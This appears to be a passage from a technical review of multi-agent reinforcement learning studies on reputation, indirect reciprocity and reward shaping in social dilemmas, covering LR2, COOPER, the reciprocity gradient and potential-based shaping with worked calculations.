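The best evidence that the participants cared about their reputations comes from a questionnaire, which doesn't depend on the model. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they had been concerned about what others thought of their cleaning. The average was 4.0 in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one.

That concern may have been practical. People could fine each other in both conditions, but they could single out a persistent free rider more easily when everyone had a different colour and a visible record. A player who cleaned to avoid losing 40 points would be responding to the game's own payoffs. The bars also helped people coordinate by showing who was already cleaning. The researchers did not vary the fines, and they introduced the colours and bars together, so the experiment can't separate these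 explanations from a desire for a good reputation.

Hughes and colleagues accept that other models may fit the same findings, but they think none of the earlier Clean Up models would predict the effect of anonymity. They inferred this from how the models work and did not run them in an anonymous condition. One earlier motive, for example, is an aversion to earning more than others, which depends on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them. But an agent with this aversion must know what the others earn. If the researchers had hidden or distorted that information, as they did with the cleaning scores, this motive might have weakened too. The reputation model's apparent advantage therefore depends partly on which information they chose to obscure.

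A second limit they report is that the agents do not have to learn that cleaning is admirable, because the reward counts only cleaning. LR2's judges, by contrast, had to learn which acts deserved a good mark. Hughes and colleagues suggest that future agents might develop their own standard of good behaviour through a process in which third parties punish whoever breaks an emerging norm, but they warn that this could also produce arbitrary or harmful norms.

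### The same dispute in economics

Economists had argued about this kind of assumption long before anyone applied it to learning agents. In their standard models, people maximise utility, a measure of how well an outcome satisfies their preferences, and utility depends on the goods and services they and their children consume. Adding a taste for status or esteem makes the models more realistic. But Postlewaite points out that if modellers are free to decide what people's interests are, they can propose a taste to explain any behaviour, so the assumption of self-interest rules nothing out.

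Postlewaite allows that the taste for high rank may be real. Evolution could have favoured ancestors who sought high rank, just as it favoured those who liked sweet food. But it is unlikely to have fixed what counts as high rank, since a desire for the most advanced university degree can hardly be innate. A modeller who writes the taste directly into the utility function has to decide what counts as high rank without much guidance.

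The alternative is to derive the concern from how others treat people of different standing. In a model by Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, people care only about consumption, but they marry and share their wealth. If the wealthiest women marry the wealthiest men, everyone has a reason to save more to attract a richer partner. They behave as if they cared about their rank, although rank does not appear in their preferences. The same people would save less in a society that ranked men by birth, because saving would no longer improve their sons' marriage prospects.

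Deriving the concern in this way leads to predictions that a fixed taste does not. If people buy expensive cars to show potential partners that they are rich, for example, they should spend more on cars in large communities than in small ones, where others already know how wealthy they are. (Postlewaite offered this as an illustration and had not tested it.)

Postlewaite also considers whether economists, once they know why people care about rank, could simply treat rank itself as a source of utility. They do something similar with hamburgers when they ignore the brain activity that makes eating them pleasant. Treating rank this way works as long as the link between rank and its benefits stays fixed, but it fails when economists study something that changes the link, such as a tax that alters the distribution of wealth and with it the benefit of a higher rank.

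The Clean Up reward takes this shortcut. It may predict well what people will do in similar games, where a bad reputation has much the same consequences. It is a poor guide to what would happen if those consequences changed, because its penalties would stay the same even in a group that treated cleaners no better than anyone else. For the same reason, it can't explain why reputations matter.

### A disciplined way to include the motive

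Bénabou and Tirole showed in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) that a modeller can include a concern for reputation and still make predictions that could prove false. In their model, how much people contribute to a good cause depends on how much they care about it, any payment they receive, and their desire to be thought generous and not greedy. People may value a good image because others treat them better or simply because they enjoy esteem, so the model allows for the taste for esteem that Postlewaite preferred to avoid.

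The way people earn esteem constrains the model. In Bénabou and Tirole's account, observers see what someone contributed and what the payment was, and infer how generous that person is likely to be. The esteem for a given contribution is therefore not fixed, but depends on the circumstances and on what everyone else is doing.

A large contribution is good evidence of generosity when nobody is paid, but weaker evidence when contributors earn y for each unit they give, because they may want the money. In a simple case, where generosity and the desire for money are unrelated and vary equally across people, observers give a contribution a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + y²) as evidence of generosity. This weight is 1 with no payment, a half when y = 1, and a fifth when y = 2.

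The payment also attracts contributions directly, so the total depends on which effect is larger. Suppose each extra unit of payment would by itself raise the average contribution by 1, and the concern for appearing generous has a strength of 4. Apart from a constant, the average contribution at payment y is then y + 4 ÷ (1 + y²). This is 4 with no payment, 3 when y = 1 and 2.8 when y = 2, and it does not return to 4 until y is about 3.7. The model therefore predicts that moderate payments reduce contributions, which is surprising for an economic model and could be contradicted by an experiment.

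Bénabou and Tirole compare it with an experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, who asked 238 people to join a blood-donor programme. The percentages who agreed were:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52 | 28 |
| Payment of about $7 | 30 | 37 |
| Same payment, with the option of giving it to charity | 53 | 33 |

The women's results fit the model well, including the recovery when donors could give the money away, which removed the doubt about their motives. The men's increase was not statistically significant. To explain why payment deterred only women, Bénabou and Tirole assume that women have more reason to want to appear caring. They do not measure this separately, so the experiment gives stronger support to the idea that payment can damage a person's image than to their account of who will respond.

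In the Clean Up model, penalties depend only on how much each player cleans, so a bonus for cleaning would leave the penalties in place and give agents another reason to clean. But in Bénabou and Tirole's model, the same bonus could reduce cleaning among people who care a great deal about their image. Researchers could test which model describes people better by offering human players a small, publicly known payment for each step of cleaning.

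## The case for learning from unmodified payoffs

In the marriage model by Cole, Mailath and Postlewaite, people save for the sake of rank even though rank does not appear in their preferences. Some machine learning researchers similarly want each agent to learn to cooperate from its environment reward alone, so that a good reputation benefits it only through the way others treat it.

Lin and colleagues object that LR2's reward "hard-codes precisely the claim the paper intends to demonstrate", which they take to be that a higher reputation is beneficial. Song and colleagues add that if a designer decides in advance that a high score is worth having, agents may adapt badly to populations that use scores differently. An agent with a reputation reward would keep making sacrifices for a high score even among partners who ignored it.

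Without a reputation reward, however, agents have to discover the value of a reputation for themselves, and those that only observe reputations often fail to do so. Both groups therefore helped their agents in other ways, which could also build in the result even though the payoffs are unmodified.

### COOPER

In COOPER, the method of Song and colleagues, each agent keeps a private score for every other agent. Scores run from −1 to 1 and start at 0. Agents share their scores with their neighbours in a social network but play against partners drawn at random from the whole population.

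In each round, an agent's gossip module first combines the agent's own scores with those of its neighbours. Its policy then chooses an action, taking into account the partner's score and how the neighbours rate the agent itself. Finally, its interaction module updates the partner's score using both players' moves in their last two encounters.

Nobody tells the modules that cooperators deserve high scores. When an action earns more than expected, the training algorithm makes that action more likely and adjusts the modules that produced the score behind it. The modules therefore learn to give whatever scores help their own agent earn more. To let this signal reach the interaction module, the algorithm trains the policy on the partner's score from after the encounter, although the agent acted on the score from before it. (The later score already reflects the action whose probability the algorithm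 is adjusting, which may bias what the agents learn.)

In the main test, ten agents played 50 rounds of the donation game with b = 0.5 and c = 0.3. They cooperated 73% of the time on a network where a few agents have many links and the rest have few, and less often on networks with more evenly spread links. To compare COOPER with LR2, Song and colleagues lowered c to 0.1, because LR2 struggled in harsher games. COOPER agents still cooperated more than LR2 agents. Agents using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, ended up defecting, although they observed the same reputation information.

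COOPER had less success in the coin game, where two agents of different colours move around a small grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. COOPER agents learned some restraint, and Song and colleagues call the improvement moderate.

Cooperation in the donation game was also sensitive to the set-up:

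| Change to the main test | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.73 |
| 30 agents | 0.40 |
| 60 agents | 0.34 |
| All scores start at −1 | 0.56 |
| Scores start at random | 0.48 |
| All scores start at 1 | 0.38 |
| Agents can misreport their scores | 0.47 |

Song and colleagues suggest that gossip takes longer to spread through a larger network. They gave every population the same number of training steps, so larger groups may also have needed more training. Starting the scores at 1 instead of 0 cut cooperation almost in half. This effect is harder to reconcile with the idea that agents create the meaning of a score from scratch, because the starting value should then matter little.

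COOPER's ability to adapt is clearer when it joins programmed agents. In one test, nine programmed agents defected unless their partner's score was above 0.5. They raised a partner's score by 0.25 for cooperating and lowered it by the same amount for defecting. Since every score began at 0, these agents would have defected forever on their own. A single COOPER agent learned to cooperate until its score passed the threshold. From a hub, it also spread favorable ratings of agents that then cooperated with it, and the programmed agents began to cooperate with one another.

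In a mixed group, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with partners who cooperated unconditionally. The mechanism claim predicts this, because an agent that cooperates to be treated better has less reason to help partners who would help it anyway.

### The objection to LR2's formula

Song and colleagues also argue that LR2's reward discourages the agents it ought to encourage. Early in training, a cooperator often meets a defector and loses c. LR2 multiplies this loss by β + (1 − β)P, where P is the cooperator's reputation, so a cooperator with a better reputation learns from a larger loss. With c = 0.3 and β = 0.5, the loss is 0.3 for a cooperator with a reputation of 1 and 0.15 for one with a reputation of 0.

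The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only losses, and the formula never makes a loss larger than it was in the game. When a badly regarded defector exploits a cooperator, the formula reduces the defector's reward from 0.5 to 0.25. It also lets a well-regarded cooperator learn from the full benefit when its partner cooperates. Whether the formula discourages cooperation therefore depends on how often cooperators meet other cooperators.

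The version of LR2 in this comparison also differed from the original. Ren and colleagues used reputations from 0 to 1, but Song and colleagues used reputations from −1 to 1. With β = 0.5, this widens the multiplier's range from 0.5 to 1 to the full range from 0 to 1, which doubles the gap between the losses that the best- and worst-regarded cooperators learn from. An agent with the worst possible reputation has every payoff multiplied by zero, so it learns from neither losses nor gains and has no immediate reason to prefer either action. COOPER's advantage may partly reflect this change.

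### What COOPER's agents learned

If every other agent ignored all records, a COOPER agent would earn the most by defecting, so the reward does not build in cooperation. But COOPER's training can include a conformity term, which penalizes an agent's gossip module for producing scores that differ from its neighbours' average. Song and colleagues set the term's weight to 0 when all the agents were learning together and to 0.5 when one COOPER agent joined programmed agents. In the second case, the learner did not learn from payoffs alone. The conformity term pushed it towards the standard of judgement it was supposed to discover, though the term did not reward cooperation.

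The agents' memory is a larger complication. Over 50 rounds, any two of the ten agents meet about five times, and each remembers its last two encounters with the other, which is enough for direct reciprocity. Song and colleagues found that cooperation failed to emerge without the interaction module and dropped considerably without the gossip module. Gossip evidently helped, but it is unclear how much of the cooperation came from direct reciprocity, because removing the interaction module removes both the memory of past play and the information that gossip would spread.

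The learned scores also do not work like ordinary reputations. When every agent was linked to every other, agents tended to defect against partners with whom they had just cooperated, and to cooperate with partners against whom they had just defected. Song and colleagues summarise the behaviour for two players, A and B, roughly as follows:

- Cooperate if the partner's score is above −0.3 and defect if it is below −0.6.
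- After cooperating, lower the partner's score by 1.
- After defecting, raise the partner's score by 1.

Two players who start with scores of 0 both cooperate, earning 0.2 each, and lower each other's scores to −1. They then both defect, earn nothing and return the scores to 0. Over time they average 0.1 per round, half what they would earn by always cooperating.

Song and colleagues describe this as a Nash equilibrium, which means neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In their check, B defects in the first round and earns 0.5. In the second round, A defects while B cooperates, and B loses 0.3. B's total is 0.2, the same as it would have earned by following the rule.

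A longer deviation is profitable. Under this rule, A's score for B depends only on A's own actions, so A keeps alternating between cooperation and defection even if B never cooperates. By always defecting, B would average 0.25 per round instead of 0.1. The rule is only a summary, since gossip and an agent's own standing also affect its choices. But if it is roughly right, the agents take turns without checking whether the other player does too.

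Agents with few links on the hub network learned a more generous strategy. They always cooperated except after mutual cooperation, when they cooperated only some of the time. This strategy also gives a partner no reward for having cooperated. COOPER thus shows that agents can reach substantial cooperation without a reputation reward, but it is weak evidence that indirect reciprocity sustains that cooperation.

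### The Reciprocity Gradient

Lin and colleagues set out to make the delayed return on a good deed easier to learn. The deed's effects also spread, which adds to the difficulty. Partners who respond to a donor's reputation earn reputations of their own for what they did, which affects what happens to them, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning learns only from the eventual payoff, which is mixed with the effects of everyone else's actions. Lin and colleagues propose calculating the deed's effect by following each link in the chain.

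In their version of the donation game, a donor gives any amount from 0 to 1, paying c per unit, and the recipient gets b per unit. The recipient then publicly rates the donor from 0 to 1. The learner has one policy for giving and another for rating. For the shortest chain, the effect of giving one more unit is

−c + b × (change in rating per unit given) × (change in reputation per unit of rating) × (change in the next donor's gift per unit of reputation)

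Suppose b = 10, c = 1, and the three changes are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6. Their product is 0.24, so an agent that gives one more unit loses 1 and gets back 2.4. The full calculation adds up every such chain, including those that pass through several agents.

The learner cannot look inside the other agents to find these numbers, so it trains small neural networks to predict their gifts and ratings from their observed behaviour. It then replays the episode with these models in place of the real agents and adds up all the chains at once using backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each part of a neural network affects its output. The result is the reciprocity gradient, the direction in which the learner should change its policies to earn more. The learner's objective remains its own game payoff.

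In the main test, the learner played with two programmed agents, a conditional cooperator and one that always defected, with b = 10 and c = 1. Over 20 runs, it earned an average of 2.225 points per interaction. This was 99% of the benchmark of 2.25, which a learner would earn by exchanging full gifts with the conditional cooperator and giving the defector nothing. In every run, the learner gave more to partners with better reputations and gave higher ratings to more generous donors. Three standard reinforcement learning methods reached between 69% and 80% of the benchmark with policies that ignored these differences.

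Lin and colleagues also tested LR2 and report that it learned to almost never cooperate, whatever its partner's reputation. They describe TD3, one of the standard methods, in the same way, but elsewhere they attribute TD3's score in this test to cooperating fully with everyone. Because these accounts of TD3 conflict, the description of LR2 is less dependable.

Lin and colleagues also gave LR2 a different reward from the formula that Ren and colleagues published. They found that the default setting in LR2's released code adds four times an agent's reputation to its payoff, and they followed the code. An agent's reputation moves halfway towards its latest ratings at each step, so a rating of 1 instead of 0 immediately adds 2 points to the reward, while the largest possible gift lowers the giver's payoff by 1. If LR2 agents gave almost nothing despite this incentive, they probably failed to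 learn what earned them good ratings. In that case, the result is evidence about how hard this game is to learn, not about whether a reputation reward makes cooperation worthwhile.

### Repeated partners

In the main test, the same pairs could meet several times in an episode, so direct reciprocity could have contributed to the 99% result. Lin and colleagues repeated the test with each donor meeting each recipient only once per episode, and the learner's payoff fell to about 79% of the benchmark. The learner still gave according to reputation in six of seven runs, but in all seven it ended up assigning every donor the same rating. If the whole population behaved this way, reputations would carry no information to act on.

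The researchers attribute the collapse to a weaker learning signal. When pairs could meet only once, a learner's rating of a partner could no longer influence how that partner treated it later in the episode, and the gradient for the rating policy was about one fifth as large.

The change also shortened each episode from roughly 18 interactions to six, because three agents form only six ordered pairs and each pair now met only once. A reputation therefore had less time to benefit the learner, so the lower payoff could reflect the shorter game as well as the loss of direct reciprocity. When the learner faced two stern judges and had to learn only how much to give, it earned 73% of the benchmark whether or not pairs could meet again. Reputation can evidently guide a learner's giving without repeated meetings, at least when the other agents already judge well.

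### Programmed opponents

The learner in these tests has an unmodified reward, but its opponents supply much of what a theory of indirect reciprocity has to explain. The conditional cooperator gives

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(x − 0.5)))

where x is the average of its own reputation and its partner's. It gives about 99% of the maximum if both reputations are perfect, half if only one is perfect and less than 1% if both are zero. When the conditional cooperator has a perfect reputation, a learner that raises its own from 0 to 1 receives about 4.9 more points from each gift. LR2 puts the value of a reputation in the learner's reward, and this experiment puts it in the opponent's program.

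That is a fair way to test whether a self-interested agent can discover what a reputation is worth. If the opponents ignored reputations, the learner would do best to give nothing, so its cooperation depends on their responses. But the experiment cannot show how a population would come to respond this way, and Lin and colleagues limit their claims to one learner facing agents with fixed behaviour. Chiva Gil's experiment is better evidence of how a population could learn these responses, because all 500 agents had to learn to discriminate, although the designer still supplied the assessment rule.

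A learner can also cooperate successfully without discriminating if the programmed agents discriminate instead. In groups of five to 30 where the other members were stern judges, the learner earned 93% to 95% of the benchmark by giving to everyone. Almost all its partners were in good standing, so it lost little by ignoring their reputations.

An agent's ratings of others have less effect on their behavior as the group grows. In another set of tests, Lin and colleagues trained only how the learner rated others, and half the opponents cooperated more when their reputations were good. The learner earned 1.20 points per interaction in a group of three but between 0.58 and 0.96 in groups of five to 30, where its rating was only one of many that each opponent received.

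Learning from unmodified payoffs can also expose weaknesses in a reputation system. Lin and colleagues ran a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation paid 3 and defecting against a cooperator paid 5. Against two stern judges, the learner earned 3.62 per round by sometimes defecting against partners in good standing before its own reputation fell. Although an engineer might prefer a reward that prevents this exploitation, it is useful evidence for the mechanism claim, since an agent with a built-in preference for cooperation would have less reason to defect in these cases.

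### Reputation in the learning rule

Other researchers use reputation to change how agents learn. In the model by Zhao and colleagues, this changes the reward too. Their game is equivalent to a donation game with b = 1 + c, played on a grid with four neighbours. The blend of payoffs that agents learn from is

(1 − r) × own average payoff + r × neighbours' average payoff

where r is the neighbours' average reputation, from 0 to 1.

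An agent that cooperates with all four neighbours lowers its own average payoff by c. It raises the neighbours' average payoff by b/4, because each neighbour plays only one of its four games with this agent. Cooperation therefore increases the training reward if r × b/4 exceeds (1 − r) × c. Zhao and colleagues derive the equivalent condition r > 4c ÷ (1 + 5c). With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.4, and cooperating in a neighbourhood of perfect reputation (r = 1) adds 0.3 to the reward.

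Suppose the neighbours have fixed policies and ignore all records. If they always cooperate, r rises to 1 and the agent's best policy is to cooperate. If they always defect, r falls to 0 and the agent's best policy is to defect. The reward has turned the dilemma into a stag hunt, even though no neighbour responds to the agent's reputation. This fits the simulations, where, with the same payoffs (c = 0.47), some runs ended in universal defection and others with about 80% of agents cooperating.

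Zhao and colleagues' threshold is the point at which cooperation starts to earn a higher training reward than defection. This casts doubt on their conclusion that reputation can promote cooperation without directly rewarding it. A designer could get the same incentive without reputation by fixing r at 0.5. With c = 0.2, cooperating would then add 0.05 to the reward, whatever anyone else did.

Li and colleagues provide a cleaner case in the runs where they removed reputation from the reward and let it affect only exploration. Their formula for an agent's exploration rate is

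ε = ε₀^(1 + tanh(ηd))

Here ε₀ is the baseline rate, η sets the strength of the effect, and d is the agent's reputation minus its neighbours' average, divided by the full range of the scale. Tanh keeps the adjustment between −1 and 1. With a baseline of 2%, η = 1 and a scale from 0 to 100, an agent 50 points below its neighbours' average explores about 12% of the time, while one 50 points above it explores about 0.3% of the time.

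Half of these exploratory moves are cooperative on average, so a persistent defector with the lower reputation would cooperate by chance in about 6% of its moves. A persistent cooperator with the higher reputation would defect by chance in fewer than 0.2%. Under a fixed exploration rate of 2%, both figures would be 1%. The rule thus favours cooperation even before it affects what the agents learn, because it makes defectors act more randomly and cooperators less randomly.

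Each agent in this model observes only its own previous action, so it cannot treat others differently according to their reputations. When reputation is not part of the reward, a better reputation changes only how often agents explore. The extra cooperation in these runs therefore cannot come from agents treating cooperators better. The designer has left the reward unmodified but built a bias towards cooperation into the learning rule.

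## Does the shaped reward still pose a dilemma?

A reputation reward changes the payoffs that an agent learns from, and a large enough change removes the dilemma. LR2's supporters and critics disagree about whether its agents learned to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma or in an easier game. Much of this disagreement can be settled by calculation. Ren and colleagues do not work out which game their agents learn from. The calculations below start from their formula and results, but the conclusions are this report's.

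### The game LR2 agents learn from

Suppose LR2's judges have learned to tell agents apart perfectly, so that cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors a reputation of 0. LR2's multiplier, β + (1 − β)P, is then 1 for cooperators and β for defectors. With R = 1 and a payoff of 0 for mutual defection, an agent's training reward from one neighbour is:

| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
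|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | S |
| Defect | βT | 0 |

The shaped reward changes only the temptation payoff, from T to βT. If βT is below 1, the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. The best reply to a defector is still to defect, because S is negative, so the Prisoner's Dilemma becomes a stag hunt. At β = 0.6, this happens for any T below about 1.67. For example, a temptation payoff of 1.3 falls to 0.78.

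*Adaptive Punishment in Social Dilemmas* (2025) similarly classifies games after adjusting the temptation and sucker's payoffs for the effect of punishment. It calls the stag hunt a "stepping stone" between the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game in which cooperating is always best.

By the table's criteria, LR2 belongs with the model by Zhao and colleagues, because both rewards turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose an agent's neighbours mark its conduct but ignore reputation when they play. Under its training reward, the agent does best to cooperate if they always cooperate and to defect if they always defect. The neighbours do have to give defectors low marks, since nothing else lowers the temptation to defect. But they don't have to treat defectors worse in the game itself, which indirect reciprocity requires.

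For an engineer, this may be a good outcome. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) discusses a more drastic change, in which each player in a Prisoner's Dilemma learns from the sum of both players' payoffs. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, each player's reward would be 8 if both cooperated, 4 if one did and 0 if neither did, so cooperating would always be best. Garrido-Merchán accepts that such a change may be the right engineering decision but argues that it "must be reported as a change to the problem".

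*Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) provides an example of such reporting. In its two-player games, each agent's reward is the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the logarithm of the other player's, and the paper derives the value of α at which cooperation becomes stable. With T = 5, R = 3 and S = 1, mutual cooperation is stable once α exceeds about 0.47. The corresponding value for LR2 is β = 1/T.

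### How many neighbours have to cooperate

A stag hunt can still end badly. If a share p of an agent's neighbours cooperate, cooperating earns it p + (1 − p)S per neighbour on average and defecting earns pβT. Cooperating is better when

p > −S ÷ (1 − S − βT)

If this threshold is below one half, cooperating is the safer choice for an agent that has no idea what its neighbours will do. Game theorists call the outcome in which everyone makes the safer choice risk-dominant. In LR2, cooperation is risk-dominant when βT is below 1 + S.

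Safety matters because learners do not reliably find the outcome with the highest reward. Garrido-Merchán points out that agents that learn independently, with some randomness in their choices, tend to settle on the risk-dominant outcome even when another would give everyone a higher reward. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), pairs of language-model agents played a repeated stag hunt. In 90% of the baseline runs they ended up hunting hares, with an average reward of 1.30 per step. When one agent had learned to influence how the other learned, they consistently hunted stags and received about 3.96.

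Ren and colleagues tested LR2 at three values of β and four temptation payoffs. They do not state S for these runs, but it was very probably −0.33, as in their other runs with these temptation payoffs. At S = −0.33, cooperation is the safer choice when βT is below 0.67.

| β | T | βT | Share of neighbours needed | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 0.650 | 48.5% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.665 | 49.6% | 0.98 |
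| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.675 | 50.4% | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 0.685 | 51.2% | 0.92 |
| 0.6 | 1.30 | 0.780 | 60.0% | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.798 | 62.0% | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.810 | 63.5% | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.37 | 0.822 | 65.0% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 1.30 | 0.910 | 78.6% | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | 1.33 | 0.931 | 82.7% | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 0.945 | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 1.37 | 0.959 | 88.9% | 0.00 |

Cooperation never increases as βT rises. In all 12 settings βT is below 1, so universal cooperation would have been stable if the judges had told cooperators and defectors apart perfectly. On this reading, LR2 agents with β = 0.7 failed to reach a good outcome that was available. With β = 0.5, cooperation was the safer choice or very close to it, and nearly everyone cooperated.

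The ordering is weaker evidence for the βT calculation than it looks. Cooperation fell as either β or T rose, and the three groups of βT values do not overlap, so sorting the results by β + T would give the same order. A sharper test would compare settings with the same product. For example, β = 0.5 with T = 1.56 and β = 0.6 with T = 1.30 both give 0.78, so they should lead to similar cooperation if it depends on βT.

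Ren and colleagues' results for ordinary stag hunts provide a second check. One of these games, with T = 0.7 and S = −0.3, is almost the same as the game LR2 agents learn from at β = 0.5 and T = 1.37, where the rescaled temptation is 0.685 and S is −0.33. In the ordinary stag hunt, baseline agents without reputations cooperated 28% of the time, while agents that observed reputations but learned from unscaled payoffs cooperated 99% of the time. LR2's 92% cooperation rate in the Prisoner's Dilemma is therefore roughly what one would expect from agents that can see reputations in a game of this kind. The rescaled reward may remove most of the temptation to defect, while the visible reputations help agents reach the better of the two remaining outcomes.

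### Limits of the simple table

The judges did not separate cooperators from defectors perfectly, and small errors of this kind can make cooperation much harder to reach. At T = 1.37, cooperators had an average reputation of about 0.75. If β was 0.6, they learned from 90% of their payoffs, which makes mutual cooperation worth 0.9 and being exploited worth about −0.30. Defecting against a cooperator is still worth 0.822. The game remains a stag hunt, but 79% of an agent's neighbours must cooperate before cooperating gives it the higher reward, compared with 65% under perfect separation. If defectors have a reputation of 0.1 instead of 0, the figure rises to 93%.

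Reputations also take time to change. Suppose the old reputation has weight m = 0.9, β = 0.6, and judges always mark cooperation 1 and defection 0. An agent starts a 20-round episode with a reputation of 0.5, all its neighbours cooperate, and later rounds are not discounted. If it always cooperates, it earns 18.4 per neighbour over the episode. If it always defects, it earns 17.7 at T = 1.30 but 18.6 at T = 1.37, because it benefits from its initial reputation for several rounds. The Prisoner's Dilemma therefore remains at the higher temptation. A lower m would bring the result closer to the simple table.

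The payoffs also don't predict which stable outcome the agents will reach. An agent on the grid has four neighbours, so any threshold between 50% and 75% requires three of them to cooperate. Six of the 12 settings fall in this range, yet their cooperation rates vary from 0.15 to 0.98. Cooperation also depended heavily on the number of partners, although the payoffs per partner were presumably the same.

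The cooperation that LR2 sustained in places at T = 2 may not fit a stag hunt. If β was also 0.6 there, the rescaled temptation was 1.2, and defecting against a cooperator still gave a higher payoff than cooperating. In that case, something beyond the change in payoffs must have supported cooperation, possibly neighbours treating defectors worse. Runs with βT above 1 are therefore a better place to look for indirect reciprocity in LR2 than the 12 settings in the table.

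### Adding a bonus for a good reputation

A designer can also add a reputation reward to the payoff instead of rescaling it. In the donation game, a short derivation from the rules, not a published experiment, shows when this reward makes cooperation worthwhile.

Suppose each agent acts once per round as a donor and once as a recipient, with different partners. The assessment rule is image scoring, so an agent's reputation is 1 if it donated at its last opportunity and 0 if it refused. The designer adds λ times the agent's new reputation to the full environment reward. A share q of the other agents discriminate, donating only to recipients with good reputations, and the rest ignore reputation.

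An agent that donates instead of refusing pays c and immediately gains λ. In the next round, it meets a discriminating donor with probability q. That donor gives it b, which it would otherwise have withheld. Because this benefit arrives a round later, it is worth γb to the learner. The effect then ends, since the agent's next action determines its next reputation. Cooperating pays when

λ + γqb > c

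The first term is the designer's payment and the second is the value of other agents' responses. With b = 5, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, the share of discriminators needed is:

| Size of bonus, λ | Share of discriminators needed, q |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 22% |
| 0.5 | more than 11% |
| 0.9 | more than 2% |
| 1.2 | none |

If λ exceeds c, cooperating pays even when q is zero, so the result is built in. If λ is smaller than c, the bonus reduces how many discriminators are needed, but some are still needed. With no bonus, the condition for cooperation to pay is the same as in Murase and Hilbe's model, which compares bk with c, except that γq replaces k.

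When nobody discriminates, this bonus has no intermediate case like LR2's stag hunt. Refusing to donate saves exactly c whether or not the partner donates, so an agent should either always donate or never donate. LR2 multiplies the payoff instead, so the penalty for a bad reputation is large when an agent exploits cooperators and zero when everyone defects.

Observer errors and gradual changes in reputation both push the bonus a designer needs above the cost of cooperating, c. If observers misread a fraction e of actions, donating improves an agent's expected reputation by only 1 − 2e. With one error in ten, both terms on the left shrink by a fifth, and λ has to exceed 1.25c to build in cooperation. If reputation is a running average, as in LR2, a single donation raises it by only 1 − m at first, and the gain then fades. The total bonus from that donation is λ(1 − m) ÷ (1 − γm). When m and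 γ are both 0.9, this is about 0.53λ, so λ has to exceed 1.9c.

Image scoring also weakens the discrimination that the second term depends on. When λ + γqb exceeds c, an agent does best by donating to everyone, including partners with bad reputations. Learners then have a reason to stop discriminating, which lowers q. If λ is below c, q may fall until cooperating is no longer an agent's best choice.

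Stern judging has the opposite effect, because refusing a bad partner earns a good reputation. With λ above c, an agent does best by helping good partners and refusing bad ones, even if nobody responds to its own reputation. The reward then builds in the discriminating policy as well as the cooperation. Evidence that trained agents discriminate doesn't by itself support the mechanism claim, because the designer may have rewarded them directly for it.

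### Paying for changes in reputation

A designer can use reputation to guide learning without paying for cooperation. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied when an extra reward leaves a learner's best policies unchanged. In their method, potential-based shaping, a function called the potential assigns a number to each state of the environment. The extra reward for moving between states is γ times the new state's potential minus the old state's potential. If the potential is λ times the agent's reputation, the bonus is

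λ × (γ × new reputation − old reputation)

The agent gains when its reputation rises and loses when it falls. Suppose its reputation is P₀ at the start, P₁ after one round and P₂ after two. From the start, the second bonus counts γ times as much as the first, so the two are worth:

- Round 1: λγP₁ − λP₀
- Round 2: λγ²P₂ − λγP₁

The P₁ terms cancel, leaving λγ²P₂ − λP₀. A third round would cancel P₂ in the same way. In a game that never ends, the discounted term shrinks towards zero, and the total is −λP₀ whatever the agent does. In a game that ends, the designer gets the same result by setting the potential to zero after the last round.

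The next table compares this bonus with an ordinary reputation reward in a two-round donation game with c = 1, λ = 2, γ = 0.9 and a starting reputation of 0.

| Conduct | Total reward for having a good reputation | Total reward for changes in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Donate, donate | 3.8 | 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 |
| Donate, refuse | 2.0 | 1.8 − 1.8 = 0 |
| Refuse, donate | 1.8 | 0 |
| Refuse, refuse | 0 | 0 |

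Donating twice lowers an agent's discounted payoff by 1.9. The ordinary reputation reward more than offsets this loss and so builds in cooperation, while the reward for changes in reputation offsets none of it.

The same cancellation occurs with several agents. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria of a game unchanged, however many of the agents receive it. If the other agents' policies are fixed, shaping changes the return from each of an agent's policies by the same amount, so its best reply stays the same. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) adds that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every game. Other forms can still be harmless in a particular game. For example, a flat bonus with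 λ below c leaves universal defection stable in the donation game.

LR2's formula lacks this guarantee because it rescales each payoff according to the current level of reputation and does not cancel the advantage later. The rewards in Clean Up and in Du and colleagues' grid model also depend on levels. If Du and colleagues rewarded their agents for changes in reputation instead, the extra incentive to cooperate would disappear.

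### When the cancellation holds

The designer has to use the same γ as the learner. If the designer leaves out γ and sets the shaped reward to λ times the change in reputation, a reward of λ(1 − γ) for having a good reputation remains in every round. With λ = 2 and γ = 0.9, this reward is 0.2, which is too small to build in cooperation when c = 1. A λ above 10 would make it large enough.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) adds that the potential has to stay within fixed limits if the game continues forever, and that setting it to zero at the end is a standard safeguard if the game stops. That safeguard matters for short episodes like LR2's. Without it, an agent in the two-round example could refuse first, donate second and keep a bonus of 1.62 for a donation that cost it 0.9 after discounting.

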